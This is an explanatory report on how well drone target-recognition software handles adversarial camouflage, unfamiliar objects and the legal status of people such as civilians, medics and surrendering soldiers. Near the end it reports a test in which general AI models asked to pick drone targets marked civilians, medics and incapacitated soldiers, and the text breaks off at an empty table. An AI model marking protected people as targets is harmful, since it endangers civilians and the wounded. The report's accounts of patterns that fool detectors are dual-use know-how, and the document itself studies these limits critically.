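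Most small drones can't run large custom models, so many developers start from the same public ones, which anyone can download and search for patterns that fool them. Simon Weckert, a Berlin artist, designed a Hawaiian shirt to hide its wearer from surveillance cameras and tested it on a free version of YOLO, according to PetaPixel's *This Hawaiian Shirt Tricks AI Surveillance Cameras Into Thinking You’re Not Human* (2026), which gives no miss rate.

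Developers usually retrain public models on their own images, which changes the weights and may stop a pattern designed against the public model from working. Yan and colleagues did not test how much protection this gives. An opponent who recovers a drone with an intact computer could extract the retrained model and design a pattern against it. If the whole fleet runs that model, the same pattern would work against every drone.

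Designers also have ways to attack a detector without knowing which model it uses. *Towards Universal Physical Adversarial Attacks* (2026) describes searching for patterns against several detectors at once, which favours patterns that exploit shared weaknesses. *Structured Adversarial Camouflage via Voronoi Diagrams* (2026) cites earlier evidence that patches computed against YOLOv10 transfer well to other detector designs. Its patterns use fixed sets of camouflage colours, so they would attract less attention from people than the garish early patches.

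### Defences and attacks on the defences

Most defences look for the patch and blank it out before detection. *Revisiting Adversarial Patch Defenses on Object Detectors* (Zheng, Sun and colleagues, 2025) compared 11 defences using 94 types of patch and 11 detectors. The patches were computed against those detectors. Without a defence, the detectors' average precision for people was 30.7 per cent. The table shows five of the defences. The worst-case column gives the lowest average for any one detector and attack, and the last column covers attacks designed with full knowledge of the defence.

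| Defence | Mean AP | Worst case | Time per image | If the attacker knows the defence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAC | 60.9 | 20.6 | 0.04 s | easily bypassed |
| NutNet | 76.5 | 55.8 | 0.07 s | weaker than DIFFender |
| NAPGuard | 75.9 | 46.9 | 0.5 s | weakened |
| PAD | 76.1 | 41.0 | about 30 s | largely unaffected |
| DIFFender | 56.2 | 12.0 | 12 s | less affected than NutNet |

No defence in the table is all three of accurate, fast and hard to bypass. A drone flying at 30 metres per second travels 2 metres in the time NutNet takes to process one image, and 900 metres in the time PAD takes. PAD is hard to attack partly because it relies on a large model that separates the objects in a picture, but that model also makes it slow. Attackers can defeat LGS, which smooths areas of busy texture, by making the pattern smoother.

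Zheng and colleagues also photographed 30 types of printed patch at distances of 3 to 9 metres and found that PAD sometimes mistook people for patches and erased them, a flaw that had not appeared in the digital test. Even without a defence, the patches quickly became less effective with distance, and AP for people rose from 60 to 85 per cent by 9 metres.

Patches that look like ordinary pictures are harder to find. The best defences raised AP by 10 and 13 points against two such types, but often by more than 35 points against more conspicuous patches. Natural-looking patches are also weaker attacks, since detectors without a defence still scored more than 70 per cent against them.

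Training on more kinds of patch helps some defences much more than others. Retraining on the new collection raised SAC's score against a patch type not in the collection from 4 to 71 per cent, but raised that of another defence, Adyolo, only from 18 to 22. Certified defences give a mathematical guarantee, but only for a limited number of patches of limited size. Patterned clothing covers most of the body, so it would probably exceed those limits, and blanking it out would leave little of the person to detect.

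Running two detectors and accepting a detection from either is simpler. People wearing the pattern computed against YOLOv8 would escape a drone running both YOLOv8 and YOLOv9 at most 14 per cent of the time, because both models have to miss. With the pattern computed against Faster R-CNN, the limit is 56 per cent. The drone would also raise the false alarms of both models and need more computing power. If it also carried a thermal camera, the pattern would have to work in two kinds of image, but neither Yan and colleagues nor Shrestha and colleagues tested this.

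Checking consistency over time can expose a pattern that changes an object's label. *When appearance and motion disagree* proposes comparing a vessel's reported class with the way it moves. Woo and Lee suggest looking for unusual changes in a target's score across video frames. Both checks need the detector to find the object at least some of the time, so neither works against a pattern that hides the target throughout the approach.

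### Laboratory results and combat evidence

Combat footage shows vehicles painted to confuse software, but there is no public evidence that anyone computed the designs. Modern Ghana's *Why Russian trucks in Ukraine are covered in ‘zebra’ camouflage* (2026) reports that pro-Russian bloggers have described the stripes since late May as a way to deceive drones' automatic tracking. TWZ's *Russian Trucks Get Dazzle Paint To Throw Off AI Enabled Drones* (2026) compares the stripes to the tyres Russia earlier placed on parked aircraft to counter weapons that match camera images to stored ones. These reports are evidence of intent but not of any effect on hit rates.

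The stripes would also matter less if a person chose the target, because a striped truck still looks like a truck to a human. A spokesman for Brave1 told RFE/RL that a human always authorises Ukraine's drone strikes, although AI may help with parts of the process.

The lack of confirmed cases is only weak evidence that computed patterns are not in use. A drone that misses a target because of such a pattern records only an ordinary scene, and a pattern in camouflage colours may look like any other paint in a photograph. But the published tests give little reason to expect a large effect at the distances from which a drone searches. The strongest results come from digital images or from a few metres away, and the field test of 2021 used three civilian cars and a detector that is now several generations old. Tests of patterns on military vehicles against a current drone's own model could fill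 this gap in the evidence, but armies that have run such tests would have good reason not to publish the results.

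## Unfamiliar objects and false confidence

A detector can also be confidently wrong about an ordinary, undisguised object, because most detectors work from a closed list of classes. If the list holds tanks, trucks and artillery and the camera shows a tractor, the software can only report a tank, a truck, a gun or nothing, since it has no label for "something else". Longer lists help only up to a point. *Towards Open World Detection* (2025) counts 80 classes in COCO and 365 in Objects365, a larger collection of everyday photographs, but no list includes a vehicle that enters service after training.

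Open-set recognition means classifying known kinds of object while rejecting kinds that were absent from training, which researchers call unknown or out-of-distribution. *FindMeIfYouCan* (Montoya, Gomez-Villa and colleagues, 2025) points out that a detector may give an unknown object a known label or ignore it, and both can be dangerous. A tractor labelled "truck" could become a drone's target. An ambulance that the detector ignores does not appear in the output, even if it is parked beside a real target.

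### How weak evidence becomes 97.6 per cent

For each candidate box, the network's last layer outputs one raw score per class, which can be any positive or negative number. Many classifiers turn these scores into percentages with a formula called softmax:

p(truck) = e^s(truck) ÷ [e^s(truck) + e^s(tank) + e^s(gun)]

Suppose a classifier gives a tractor scores of −1 for truck, −5 for tank and −6 for gun. All three scores are negative, so the evidence for every class is weak. The exponentials are 0.3679, 0.0067 and 0.0025, which add up to 0.3771. Softmax gives "truck" a probability of 0.3679 ÷ 0.3771, or 97.6 per cent.

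A sigmoid instead converts each score separately, with p = 1 ÷ (1 + e^−s), so the truck score of −1 becomes 27 per cent. The table compares the tractor with a real truck whose scores are all 10 points higher.

| Object | Scores for truck, tank, gun | Softmax, "truck" | Sigmoid, "truck" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tractor | −1, −5, −6 | 97.6% | 26.9% |
| Truck | 9, 5, 4 | 97.6% | 99.99% |

Softmax cannot tell the two objects apart because it depends only on the differences between scores. *An Empirical Study of Open-Set Gesture Recognition on WiFi BVP Features* describes the same flaw, that softmax must divide all of the probability among the known classes even when the input belongs to none of them. Some detectors add a "background" class to take up part of the probability. They learn to use it for grass, sky and buildings, but a tractor looks more like a truck than like grass, so they may still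 label it a truck.

Recent YOLO models and RT-DETR use sigmoids, so they avoid this error. But the tractor's score of 27 per cent still passes the usual YOLO default threshold of 25 per cent.

### Look-alikes and objects far from the training data

Sigmoid detectors still make mistakes on look-alikes. Training raises the truck score on trucks and lowers it on everything else in the training images. If those images contain no tractors, the detector isn't trained to give tractors a low truck score.

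For example, a simplified network might add 2 points for large wheels, 1.5 for a cab and 2 for a load bed, then subtract 2.5. A truck with all three features scores 3, which a sigmoid turns into 95 per cent. A tractor without a load bed scores 1, or 73 per cent, but a tractor pulling a trailer that the network counts as a load bed scores 3, the same as the truck. *Evidence-Guided Unknown Rejection for High-Confidence Near-Known Unknowns* (2026) makes a distinction that applies here, between high confidence and sufficient evidence for the class.

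Confidence can also grow as an object moves further from the training data. Most vision networks are built from layers whose outputs, for large inputs, keep changing linearly beyond the values seen in training. Suppose the truck score is 2x − 3, where x measures some feature, and x never exceeded 3 in training. The largest score in training was 3, which gives a confidence of 95 per cent. An unfamiliar object with x = 6 scores 9, which gives 99.99 per cent, although the formula was never tested at that value in training. An unusually hot object in a thermal image might push a feature out of range in this way. *Open-Set Recognition of Human Activities from Head-Mounted Inertial Sensor* notes the same overconfidence in softmax outputs for inputs far from the training data.

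More often, though, detectors overlook very unfamiliar objects. Like the unlabelled tank under a net, any object without a label is treated as background during training, because a high score outside the labelled boxes counts as an error. *Efficient Brood Cell Detection in Layer Trap Nests for Bees and Wasps* (2026) addresses this in YOLO by leaving areas with unlabelled objects out of the error calculation. Unlabelled tractors in combat training footage would make a detector less likely to report tractors as trucks, but also less likely to report them at all.

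Montoya and colleagues tested versions of YOLOv8, RT-DETR and the two-stage detector Faster R-CNN on kinds of object they had not been trained to recognise. The detectors had learned either 20 everyday classes or the objects in driving scenes. Methods that flag doubtful reports as unknown found about 14 per cent of the unknown objects that resembled a known class, such as a fox for a detector trained on dogs, but only 3 to 9 per cent of the least similar objects. However, the detectors also gave the look-alikes a known label more often.

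### Measuring false confidence

Calibration error measures the gap between a model's confidence and how often it is right. Testers sort the model's reports into groups by confidence, calculate the gap in each group and average the gaps, weighted by group size. Suppose 200 reports have an average confidence of 90 per cent and 150 of them (75 per cent) are right, while another 300 have an average confidence of 50 per cent and 135 (45 per cent) are right. The gaps are 15 and 5 points, and the weighted average is 9 points, or 0.09.

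A low calibration error on known classes is weak evidence that a system's confidence will be reliable on unknown ones. *Physically Consistent Risk Calibration for Open-World Alarm Filtering* tested software that recognises activities from vibrations in a buried optical fibre. On known activities, the software was 99.9 per cent accurate, with a calibration error of 0.024 and an average confidence of 97.5 per cent. On unknown activities, its average confidence was still 84.5 per cent. It labelled nearly all drilling as a passing vehicle and nearly all climbing as walking, with an average confidence of 97.6 per cent for the climbing.

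Two other measures describe how well a score separates known from unknown objects. AUROC is the chance that a randomly chosen known object scores higher than a randomly chosen unknown one, so 50 per cent is no better than guessing. The false-positive rate at 95 per cent recall, or FPR95, is the share of unknown objects accepted as known when the threshold is set to accept 95 per cent of known objects.

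Suppose software gives trucks, a known class, an average familiarity score of 3, and tractors, an unknown class, an average of 1. Both sets of scores follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1. The AUROC is 92 per cent. The threshold that keeps 95 per cent of the trucks is 1.36, and 36 per cent of the tractors pass it. Software with an AUROC above 90 per cent can therefore accept more than a third of unknown objects as known.

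Neither AUROC nor FPR95 counts objects that the detector did not report. In one test set Montoya and colleagues examined, Faster R-CNN reported nothing in 59 per cent of the images, so its AUROC and FPR95 described only the remaining 41 per cent. AUROC also shares AP's weakness of averaging over all thresholds. *Circumventing Magnitude Collapse via Modular Two-Stage Open-Set Recognition* (2026) therefore adds a measure of accuracy at a single threshold, chosen beforehand on separate images.

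### Filtering the reports

The simplest remedy is to reject every report whose confidence falls below a threshold. Energy scores use the raw scores instead of the percentages:

E = −ln(e^s1 + e^s2 + e^s3 + …)

The tractor and the truck in the first example get the same percentage from softmax, but their energies differ, at 0.98 for the tractor and −9.02 for the truck. According to *OSAD* (2024), OpenMax models how far objects of the known classes usually lie from their class averages inside the network, and recalculates the probabilities to allow for an unknown class. Nearest-neighbour filters compare each new object with the most similar ones in the training data.

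A developer can't pick a filter for unknown objects from results on another model. Energy scores did best in *An open-set hybrid CNN-TCN network for human action recognition*, with an AUROC of 94.6 per cent on ten unknown actions, compared with 91.3 for OpenMax and 88.7 for softmax. *TriScore* (2026) reports an average FPR95 of 51 per cent for both softmax and energy on four sets of small images. On YOLOv10, energy did worst. In *Revisiting Out-of-Distribution Detection in Real-time Object Detection*, Wu, He and colleagues (2025) found that about 90 per cent of the detections of unknown objects passed an energy filter set to keep 95 per cent of the known ones, compared with 76 to 87 per cent for softmax and 57 to 70 per cent for a nearest-neighbour filter.

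Errors in the test images distort such figures. Wu and colleagues checked a widely used set of images meant to contain only unknown objects and estimated that about 13 per cent of the objects reported in them belonged to known classes. Removing the faulty images lowered FPR95 by 5.6 points for a detector trained on driving scenes and by 9.9 points for one trained on everyday classes.

### Training with outliers

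Developers can also train a detector to ignore look-alikes. Wu and colleagues collected about 2,000 images of objects that resembled known classes but did not belong to them, labelled everything in them as background, and trained YOLOv10 further on these and the original images. They then counted the false detections on 1,000 images of similar unknown objects and 1,000 images of very different ones, at a confidence threshold of 0.25.

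| Known classes | Test images | Original detector | With filter | Trained with outliers | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Driving | Similar | 701 | 363 | 133 | 80 |
| Driving | Very different | 666 | 371 | 85 | 47 |
| Everyday | Similar | 946 | 443 | 326 | 134 |
| Everyday | Very different | 440 | 174 | 131 | 60 |

In every case, training with outliers eliminated more false reports than the nearest-neighbour filter did, but it lowered mAP on the known classes by about one point in the driving test. It did not noticeably lower scores on objects smaller than 32 by 32 pixels, though Wu and colleagues attribute this to those scores already being low.

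To collect outliers, someone must guess which look-alikes the detector will meet. For a drone, that means tractors, combine harvesters, ambulances and fire engines, seen from above. *Foundations of Unknown-aware Machine Learning* (2025) describes a method that avoids this guessing by generating artificial outliers inside the network, from combinations of features that are rare for every known class. In the examples shown, the method reduced false detections and lowered the confidence of those that remained.

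### Open-set detectors, text prompts and ensembles

Filters can reject only what a detector has already reported. An open-set detector also draws boxes around objects of unknown kinds. Zhang, Lu and Betz (2026), in *Beyond Known Objects*, compared five such detectors, including their own NAN-SPOT, on 890 everyday photographs containing 1,853 unknown objects. All five build on Deformable DETR, which needs far more computation than the compact YOLO models on cheap drones.

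| Detector | Strict mAP, known classes | Unknown objects found | Unknowns reported as known |
|---|---|---|---|
| CAT | 49.9% | 9.6% | 4,131 |
| OW-DETR | 45.7% | 13.5% | 3,755 |
| PROB | 48.4% | 37.6% | 1,855 |
| HYP-OW | 48.6% | 37.5% | 881 |
| NAN-SPOT | 49.3% | 39.2% | 308 |

Three figures in the last column exceed the number of unknown objects, so the column must include repeated boxes on the same object. CAT has the highest score on known classes and the most false labels, so ordinary mAP would not reveal the false labels. Even the best detector missed six in ten unknown objects, partly because the test required boxes to fit tightly.

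NAN-SPOT shows that confidence alone is not enough to tell unknown objects from background, because their scores largely overlap in an ordinary detector. Zhang and colleagues therefore combined confidence with the strength of the signals in the network's last layer and the size and position of the box. A small add-on model, trained in minutes on a few hundred images, uses these to estimate whether a box contains any object at all.

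Open-vocabulary models look for objects named in a list of words, instead of a fixed set of classes. The model converts each word and each part of the image into a list of numbers, and reports a match if the two lists are similar enough. An operator could add "tractor" or "ambulance" without retraining the model, but must think to do so. Among the YOLO models that Liezenga and colleagues tested on military images, the open-vocabulary YOLO-World scored highest as released, though still below 30 per cent.

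A text prompt can also lead a model to report objects that aren't there. *MissingBench-Verified* (2026) asked text-prompted models to find a part of an object in photographs and in copies with that part digitally removed. At its default threshold, OWLv2 found 47 per cent of the parts that were present and correctly reported nothing in 84 per cent of the edited copies. A lower threshold raised the share found to 81 per cent, but the model then reported the missing part in more than half of the edited copies. *Does Your VFM Speak Plant?* (2026) found that adding an empty prompt to YOLO-World's list of text prompts, to absorb weak matches, substantially reduced false reports in cluttered farm scenes.

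An ensemble runs several separately trained networks and treats disagreement between them as a warning. If five networks rate the chance that a tractor is a truck at 90, 75, 40, 20 and 15 per cent, the spread shows that the label is unreliable, although one network alone might have been confident. YOLOv10n ran at 32 frames per second on a Jetson Orin Nano, so five copies would run at about six, and a drone flying at 30 metres per second would cover about 5 metres between results. Networks trained on the same images can share mistakes, and they would probably all label a tractor with a trailer as a truck.

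### Tests on military vehicles

*Simultaneous Classification of Objects with Unknown Rejection (SCOUR) Using Infra-Red Sensor Imagery* (Cuellar, Brignac and colleagues, 2025) tested rejection of unknown objects on the US Army's mid-wave infrared collection. The method multiplies the outputs of two networks, one trained to classify known vehicles and the other to score how well each image fits the chosen class. The table gives AUROC in per cent for this method and three others. The "plain classifier" is a well-trained network with a confidence threshold.

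| Known vehicles | Unknown vehicles | SCOUR | ARPL + CS | CAC | Plain classifier |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seven military types | T-72, ZSU-23, pickup, SUV | 90 | 56 | 76 | 80 |
| Tracked | Wheeled | 79 | 61 | 67 | 53 |
| Wheeled | Tracked | 87 | 45 | 53 | 80 |

Two methods designed for unknown objects did worse than the plain classifier in two of the three tests, and ARPL + CS once scored below the 50 per cent expected from guessing. If the scores followed the bell curves in the truck and tractor example, a method with an AUROC of 90 per cent would accept 43 per cent of unknown vehicles as known, at a threshold that keeps 95 per cent of known ones. A method with an AUROC of 79 per cent would accept 69 per cent.

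Unknown objects are harder to reject at longer distances. *Open-Set Automatic Target Recognition* (Safaei, VS and colleagues, 2022) used the same collection, with five vehicle types as known and three as unknown. Its classifier gave each known class its own yes-or-no output, as sigmoid detectors do, and tested whether the output for the chosen class was high enough. AUROC fell from 96.3 per cent at 1,000 metres to 87.5 at 3,000 on thermal images, and from 98.6 to 92.0 on visible images. A softmax threshold scored 1 to 3 points lower at those distances. Results at 3,000 metres varied by several points depending on which vehicles were treated as unknown, so the differences between methods at that distance are uncertain.

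Safaei and colleagues also tested the complete decision, with "unknown" as a sixth possible answer. Their method was right 86 per cent of the time on images from all distances. These tests were easier than a real search because the researchers cropped each vehicle from the frame using a hand-drawn box, so a detector did not have to find it.

The same problem affects recognition in synthetic aperture radar (SAR) images, which are built from echoes collected as the aircraft moves. *Fifty Years of SAR Automatic Target Recognition* (Zhou, Liu and colleagues, 2025) lists new target categories among the conditions a recognition system must handle, and describes real-world deployment as still challenging. The main radar benchmark, MSTAR, has been in use for about three decades and shows military vehicles in the centre of each image, as *Towards a Large Language-Vision Question Answering Model for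 MSTAR Automatic Target Recognition* (2026) notes.

*Electromagnetic Scattering Kernel Guided Reciprocal Point Learning for SAR Open-Set Recognition* (2024) trained models on seven MSTAR vehicles and held back three others as unknown. Models that classified the known vehicles better also tended to reject the unknown ones better. Cuellar and colleagues' infrared results do not fully support this pattern. Switching to a network called ResNet-18 raised their accuracy on known vehicles from 82.9 to 83.8 per cent, but AUROC for detecting unknown objects fell from 90 to 82.

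### What rejection costs

Every filter also rejects some real targets. If a detector finds 83 per cent of the tanks and a filter keeps 95 per cent of those, recall falls to 79 per cent. Tightening the filter to reject more tractors lowers recall further. NAN-SPOT has the same trade-off inside the detector. As Zhang and colleagues raised the confidence required for a known label, the share of unknown objects found rose steadily and mAP on known classes fell.

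The targets lost are unlikely to be a random sample. Wu and colleagues found that the filter often rated birds with rare shapes or colours as less familiar than objects that were not birds, so keeping 95 per cent of the known objects required a looser threshold. Without these unusual birds in the test images, the share of unknown objects that passed a nearest-neighbour filter fell from 54 to 45 per cent. A tank under an improvised cage is a similar case, and a developer who sets the filter loose enough to keep it will also let through more tractors.

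### When shift and novelty coincide

A drone can meet unfamiliar objects in unfamiliar conditions, and domain shift then changes the scores that the filter uses. In the truck and tractor example, suppose fog lowers the average familiarity score from 3 to 2 for trucks and from 1 to 0.5 for tractors. At the old threshold of 1.36, the software keeps only 74 per cent of the trucks and lets through 20 per cent of the tractors. Restoring 95 per cent recall would mean lowering the threshold to 0.36, and 56 per cent of the tractors would then pass. In flight, the software has no labelled images to measure the change, so it would keep using the old threshold.

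Published figures often don't show this problem because testers choose the threshold on the test data. *Cross-Receiver Open-Set Radio Frequency Fingerprinting via Structure-First Adaptation* (2026), a paper on identifying radio transmitters with a new receiver, separates two error rates. One uses a threshold chosen on signals from the new receiver. The other uses a threshold set earlier on data from the old receiver, and only this rate describes a system in use.

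Unfamiliar events can push false alarms above a set limit even when the sensor stays the same. In the optical-fibre study, a filter held false alarms to a chosen rate on harmless events of known kinds, but in simulated tests it gave false alarms on 42 to 64 per cent of harmless events of unknown kinds.

Few tests of target recognition combine unknown objects with changes in how known ones appear. *An Entropy-Awareness Meta-Learning Method for SAR Open-Set ATR* (2023) added unknown vehicles to radar image tests that changed the viewing angle or used a different version of a known vehicle, and reports that its method still rejected the unknown vehicles well. The infrared results probably overstate how well the methods work, because known vehicles look more familiar when the test and training images come from the same recordings, as can easily happen with the US Army's collection.

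## Telling civilians, combatants and surrendering people apart

Even a detector that never misclassified an object would sort objects only by how they look. Whether an attacker may lawfully strike a person depends on that person's legal status, which detectors do not report. Liezenga and colleagues scored everyone in their military test as "person". The survey *Person Recognition in Aerial Surveillance* (2025) divides the public datasets of people filmed from the air into those that label only humans and those that label humans among other objects. Neither kind of label records which side a person is on or what that person is doing there.

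### The legal categories

The rules come mainly from the four Geneva Conventions of 1949, which every state has accepted, and their First Additional Protocol of 1977, which covers wars between states. Russia and Ukraine are parties to the protocol. The United States is not, though it accepts many of the protocol's rules as customary law.

Combatants are the members of a warring party's armed forces, except medical staff and chaplains. The enemy may attack them even when they are asleep, retreating or unarmed. Combatants must distinguish themselves from civilians while attacking or preparing to attack, usually by wearing a uniform, although the protocol accepts that in some situations a fighter can do no more than carry arms openly.

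The protocol defines civilians as everyone who does not belong to the armed forces. They lose their protection only "for such time as they take a direct part in hostilities", a phrase the protocol does not define. Under guidance published by the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) in 2009, an act counts as direct participation if it is likely to cause military harm or injure protected people, causes that harm directly, and supports one side against the other. Laying a mine on a road meets this test, but baking bread for soldiers does not.

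Medical personnel are people whom a party to a conflict assigns exclusively to finding, moving or treating the wounded, or to running medical units. They keep their protection even if they carry light weapons to defend themselves and their patients. The red cross or red crescent shows this protection but does not create it, so a medic without an armband is still protected.

A person is hors de combat (out of the fight) if they are in enemy hands, have clearly expressed an intention to surrender, or cannot defend themselves because of wounds or sickness. They remain protected as long as they commit no hostile act and do not try to escape.

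| Person | Legal test | What a camera could record | What it cannot record |
|---|---|---|---|
| Combatant | Belongs to a party's armed forces | Uniform, helmet, weapon, position in a trench | Membership, if the clothes are mixed; allegiance, if both sides dress alike |
| Civilian | Does not belong to them | Civilian clothes, tools, children nearby | Whether the person is a soldier out of uniform; the reason for being there |
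| Civilian taking a direct part | Is carrying out a hostile act now | Firing, digging in a road, carrying boxes | The purpose of the act; whether it is over |
| Medical personnel | Does only medical work | Emblem, stretcher, one person bandaging another | The assignment; whether the emblem is genuine |
| Person hors de combat | Captured, surrendering or incapacitated, and neither fighting nor fleeing | Raised hands, white cloth, discarded weapon, blood, stillness | Intention, consciousness, ability to fight |

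The third column lists objects and postures, which a detector can learn from labelled images. Even a camera with a hundred times the resolution would not show most of the facts in the last column, or a person's past conduct. A civilian who shot at a patrol yesterday and has gone back to ploughing is protected from attack again today, while a conscript who has never fired a shot is not.

### Why the visible cues mislead

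Carrying a weapon does not reliably distinguish combatants from civilians. In many rural areas, farmers carry guns to protect livestock. Police officers carry rifles and are normally civilians, unless the state has made them part of its armed forces. An unarmed soldier asleep in a dugout is a lawful target. Even a perfect weapon detector would therefore misclassify all three if it were used to pick out combatants. An imperfect one would also mistake spades, sticks or camera tripods for weapons, since telling a rifle from a rake requires what the US Army calls identification.

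Clothing is no more dependable. Hunters and some aid volunteers wear camouflage, and soldiers short of kit wear civilian jackets and trainers. Both armies in Ukraine use coloured tape or armbands to tell their own troops from the enemy's. A band 10 centimetres wide, about the width of a medic's armband, covers a single pixel at 100 metres on the daylight camera from the earlier examples. Thermal cameras don't detect colour, so at night a printed red cross may offer no protection from a drone.

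A wounded soldier's movement may not show whether he is protected from attack. If he is crawling, he may be incapacitated and dragging himself towards help, in which case he is protected, or he may be looking for cover and still able to fight, in which case he is not. His rifle may lie a metre away because he dropped it or because he is crawling towards it. From above, the two cases look the same for several seconds, and many attack runs leave less time than that after the target becomes clear.

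Raised arms are the best-known sign of surrender, but soldiers also raise both arms to fire a shotgun at an approaching drone. The gun is hardest to see when it is aimed at the drone, because only its muzzle end faces the camera, and a muzzle end 5 centimetres across covers one pixel at 48 metres. A detector trained to spare people with raised arms could therefore spare the shooter.

Drones cannot take prisoners, but the protocol does not make protection depend on the attacker's ability to hold anyone. It requires forces that capture people they cannot evacuate to release them safely. In practice, surrender to drones has worked because somebody was watching. In 1991, Iraqi soldiers on Failaka Island waved white cloth at a US Navy reconnaissance drone, whose crew saw them on a screen. Nobody can see such a gesture through a drone that has lost its link. Tom's Hardware, relaying an interview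 in New Scientist, describes a one-off Ukrainian test of ten drones sent to the front with no connection and no video. "Everything it sees will be killed," said Kokhanovskyy, a figure in Ukraine's defence industry. If the drones worked as he described, soldiers in that area had no way to surrender.

### Recognising weapons from the air

There is little public evidence on how well drones recognise armed people. In *Design of a Security Concept Utilizing BVLOS Flights and YOLO-Based Object Detection*, Bacik, Hric and Perdukova (2025) sought to detect armed intruders around critical infrastructure, but found no verified dataset of labelled aerial images of people carrying weapons. They made their own by using small drones to film actors carrying a gas gun, and added altered copies to increase the set from about 500 photographs to about 1,200.

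The drones flew only 2 to 5 metres up, and the paper does not give their distance from the actors. The medium-sized YOLO11 model reached a precision of 85.8 per cent and a recall of 80.6 per cent, so about one in seven of its detections was wrong and it missed about one object in five. These figures combine people and guns, and Bacik and colleagues saw noticeably lower confidence on the guns. If the combined recall is a plain average of the two classes, a model that found 95 per cent of the people would have found only 66 per cent of the guns. Bacik and colleagues report no test at a site absent from the training images.

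*Handgun detection using combined human pose and weapon appearance* (2020) describes firearm detectors as promising but prone to an unacceptable number of false alarms in scenes unlike those they were trained on. A false alarm wastes a minute of a security guard's time, but it could lead a drone that attacks armed people to attack an unarmed person. The paper combines the object's appearance with the posture of the person holding it, which may help when someone holds a phone or drill in one hand. It would help less in telling a farmer with a shotgun from a combatant.

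Objects quickly become harder to detect with distance. Becker and colleagues found that detectors miss almost everything smaller than about 6 pixels in the network's input. On the same camera, a 90-centimetre rifle seen side-on shrinks to that size at 48 metres after the frame is resized. A drone flying at 30 metres per second would reach its target from there in 1.6 seconds.

Some developers train detectors to recognize a "soldier" class instead of weapons. *Federated Learning for Object Detection* (2026) uses KIIT-MiTA, a public set of drone images with seven classes, all military, including soldier, tank and vehicle. A detector trained only on these classes learns to tell a soldier from a field or a tank, but it isn't taught to tell a soldier from a civilian such as a shepherd. It could still score high on the dataset's own images despite this gap.

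### Poses, gestures and wounds

For *Archangel* (2022), the US Army Research Laboratory flew a drone in 52 circles around people in civilian clothes who were standing, kneeling or lying flat. It recorded the drone's position each time, so testers can measure how detection changes with posture and viewpoint. *Gun Source and Muzzle Head Detection* (2020), which analysed videos of shootings, found that a standard detector struggled with shooters who lay flat, and noted that people in this position are extremely rare in training images. The wounded also lie flat, so a drone that hunts people may overlook them, which would spare them. But a drone attacking a vehicle may fail to notice the wounded lying beside it.

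Gesture recognition works well at short range when the person wants to be understood. For *UAV-GESTURE* (2019), Perera, Law and Chahl filmed 13 aircraft and helicopter guidance signals outdoors from a drone, and a recogniser based on body joints was right 91.9 per cent of the time. *UAV Control with Vision-based Hand Gesture Recognition over Edge-Computing* (2025) tested three methods. Software that tracks points on the hand was right 96 per cent of the time overall, while the accuracy of the other two fell sharply beyond a metre or two. The hand-tracking software was still right almost 90 per cent of the time at 5 metres, but an attacking drone covers that distance in a sixth of a second.

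People also find distant hand signals hard to recognise. *Ultra-Range Gesture Recognition using a Web-Camera in Human-Robot Interaction* (2023) tested how well ten volunteers could name which of six gestures a person was making. Their success rate fell to about half at 19 to 25 metres, compared with one in six for random guessing. Raised arms are larger than fingers and should remain visible from farther away, but the study did not test them.

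These results are little help in judging whether a drone would recognise surrender, because the performers were cooperative. They knew the list of signals, stood in view and repeated them cleanly. A surrendering soldier may be exhausted, half behind a wall, holding up one arm because the other is broken, or waving a shirt. The recognisers also choose only from a fixed list of classes. Perera and colleagues' 13 signals are all commands for aircraft, so a person giving up would be assigned one of those commands or ignored.

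Rescue research comes closer to the legal question. *Estimation of Human Condition at Disaster Site Using Aerial Drone Images* (2023) aims to distinguish people who have collapsed from those who are evacuating or calling for help, and cites one attempt to separate the injured from "camouflaged fakers" with radar and a multispectral camera. The most realistic trials are part of a competition run by DARPA, the US military's research agency, in which robots find and assess mock casualties without touching them. *A Bayesian Reasoning Framework for Robotic Systems in Autonomous Casualty Triage* (2026) describes field tests with 20 casualties amid fog, dust and obstacles. Teams scored points for reporting severe bleeding, breathing trouble, wounds and alertness, and a correct report of severe bleeding earned double points if it came early.

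The machines in that contest had more time than an attack drone does. *Multimodal Bayesian Network for Robust Assessment of Casualties in Autonomous Triage* (2025) describes runs of up to thirty minutes in the Open Battlefield and Convoy Ambush scenarios. *A Multi-Robot Platform for Robotic Triage Combining Onboard Sensing and Foundation Models* (2025) estimates heart and breathing rates from signals recorded over time, which requires a steady view that a diving attack drone never has. *ATRACT* (2026), a project on drone triage for wounded soldiers, keeps a human in charge and adds sensors worn by the soldiers, which an attacker would not have on enemy wounded. Even so, it calls assessment on the battlefield a challenging problem. The contest also scored signs of injury, whereas an attacker needs to know whether the injured person can still fight.

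No public study gives error rates for a system that recognises surrender from a drone's camera, though armies may have run tests that they have not published. A convincing test would need footage, taken from a moving drone at realistic distances, of people surrendering in many ways and of others doing things that look similar, such as aiming upwards or carrying a load on the head. To show with 95 per cent confidence that the software misses fewer than one surrender in a hundred, testers would need about 300 separate surrenders without a miss, and 300 frames of the same few actors would not meet that requirement.

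A working surrender detector would also change how soldiers behave. If raised hands reliably turned drones away, troops could raise them while crossing open ground and then go on fighting. Faking surrender to kill or capture an enemy is a war crime, but raising hands only to get past a drone is harder to classify. The more often troops did this, the more pressure an army would face to switch the detector off.

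### The Vals AI test of general models

The detectors above recognise a few dozen classes at most. Large general models such as Claude and GPT can describe an ambulance, a press vest or a man with his hands up, and could in principle explain the rules that protect them. *Frontier models have few guardrails around autonomous weapons* (2026), published on 17 November by the San Francisco evaluation company Vals AI, examined what such models do when asked to pick targets. Vals AI researchers Geby Jaff and Anthony Ozerov tested 14 models from eight developers, according to EconoTimes' *AI Models Marked Civilians and Iran School as Military Targets in Tests* (2026).

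Albeu's *Sistemet e inteligjencës artificiale do të godisnin shkollat, mjekët ndihmës dhe civilët* describes a drone test set on a fictional battlefield in eastern Ukraine. Researchers built the battlefield as a 3D scene with trenches, villages, armoured vehicles, soldiers, civilians, journalists, ambulances and medics. They saved frames from almost 200 viewpoints, imitating attack, bomber and observation drones, then used an image model to make the frames look more realistic and added some real war footage. The models being tested had to draw boxes around military targets.

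The models' target markings often included civilians, ambulances and soldiers who were surrendering or incapacitated. NDTV's *AI Models Now Pick Military Targets, Claude Among Most Willing* reports that, in frames released with the study, Claude Opus 5.5 marked medical staff and, in one scene, 14 civilians. The table shows how often some of the models marked at least one target when simply asked to. Its figures come from NDTV, Albeu and IBTimes UK's *Claude's Terrifying Drone Warfare Weakness Revealed*.

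| Model | Developer | Responses with at least one mark |
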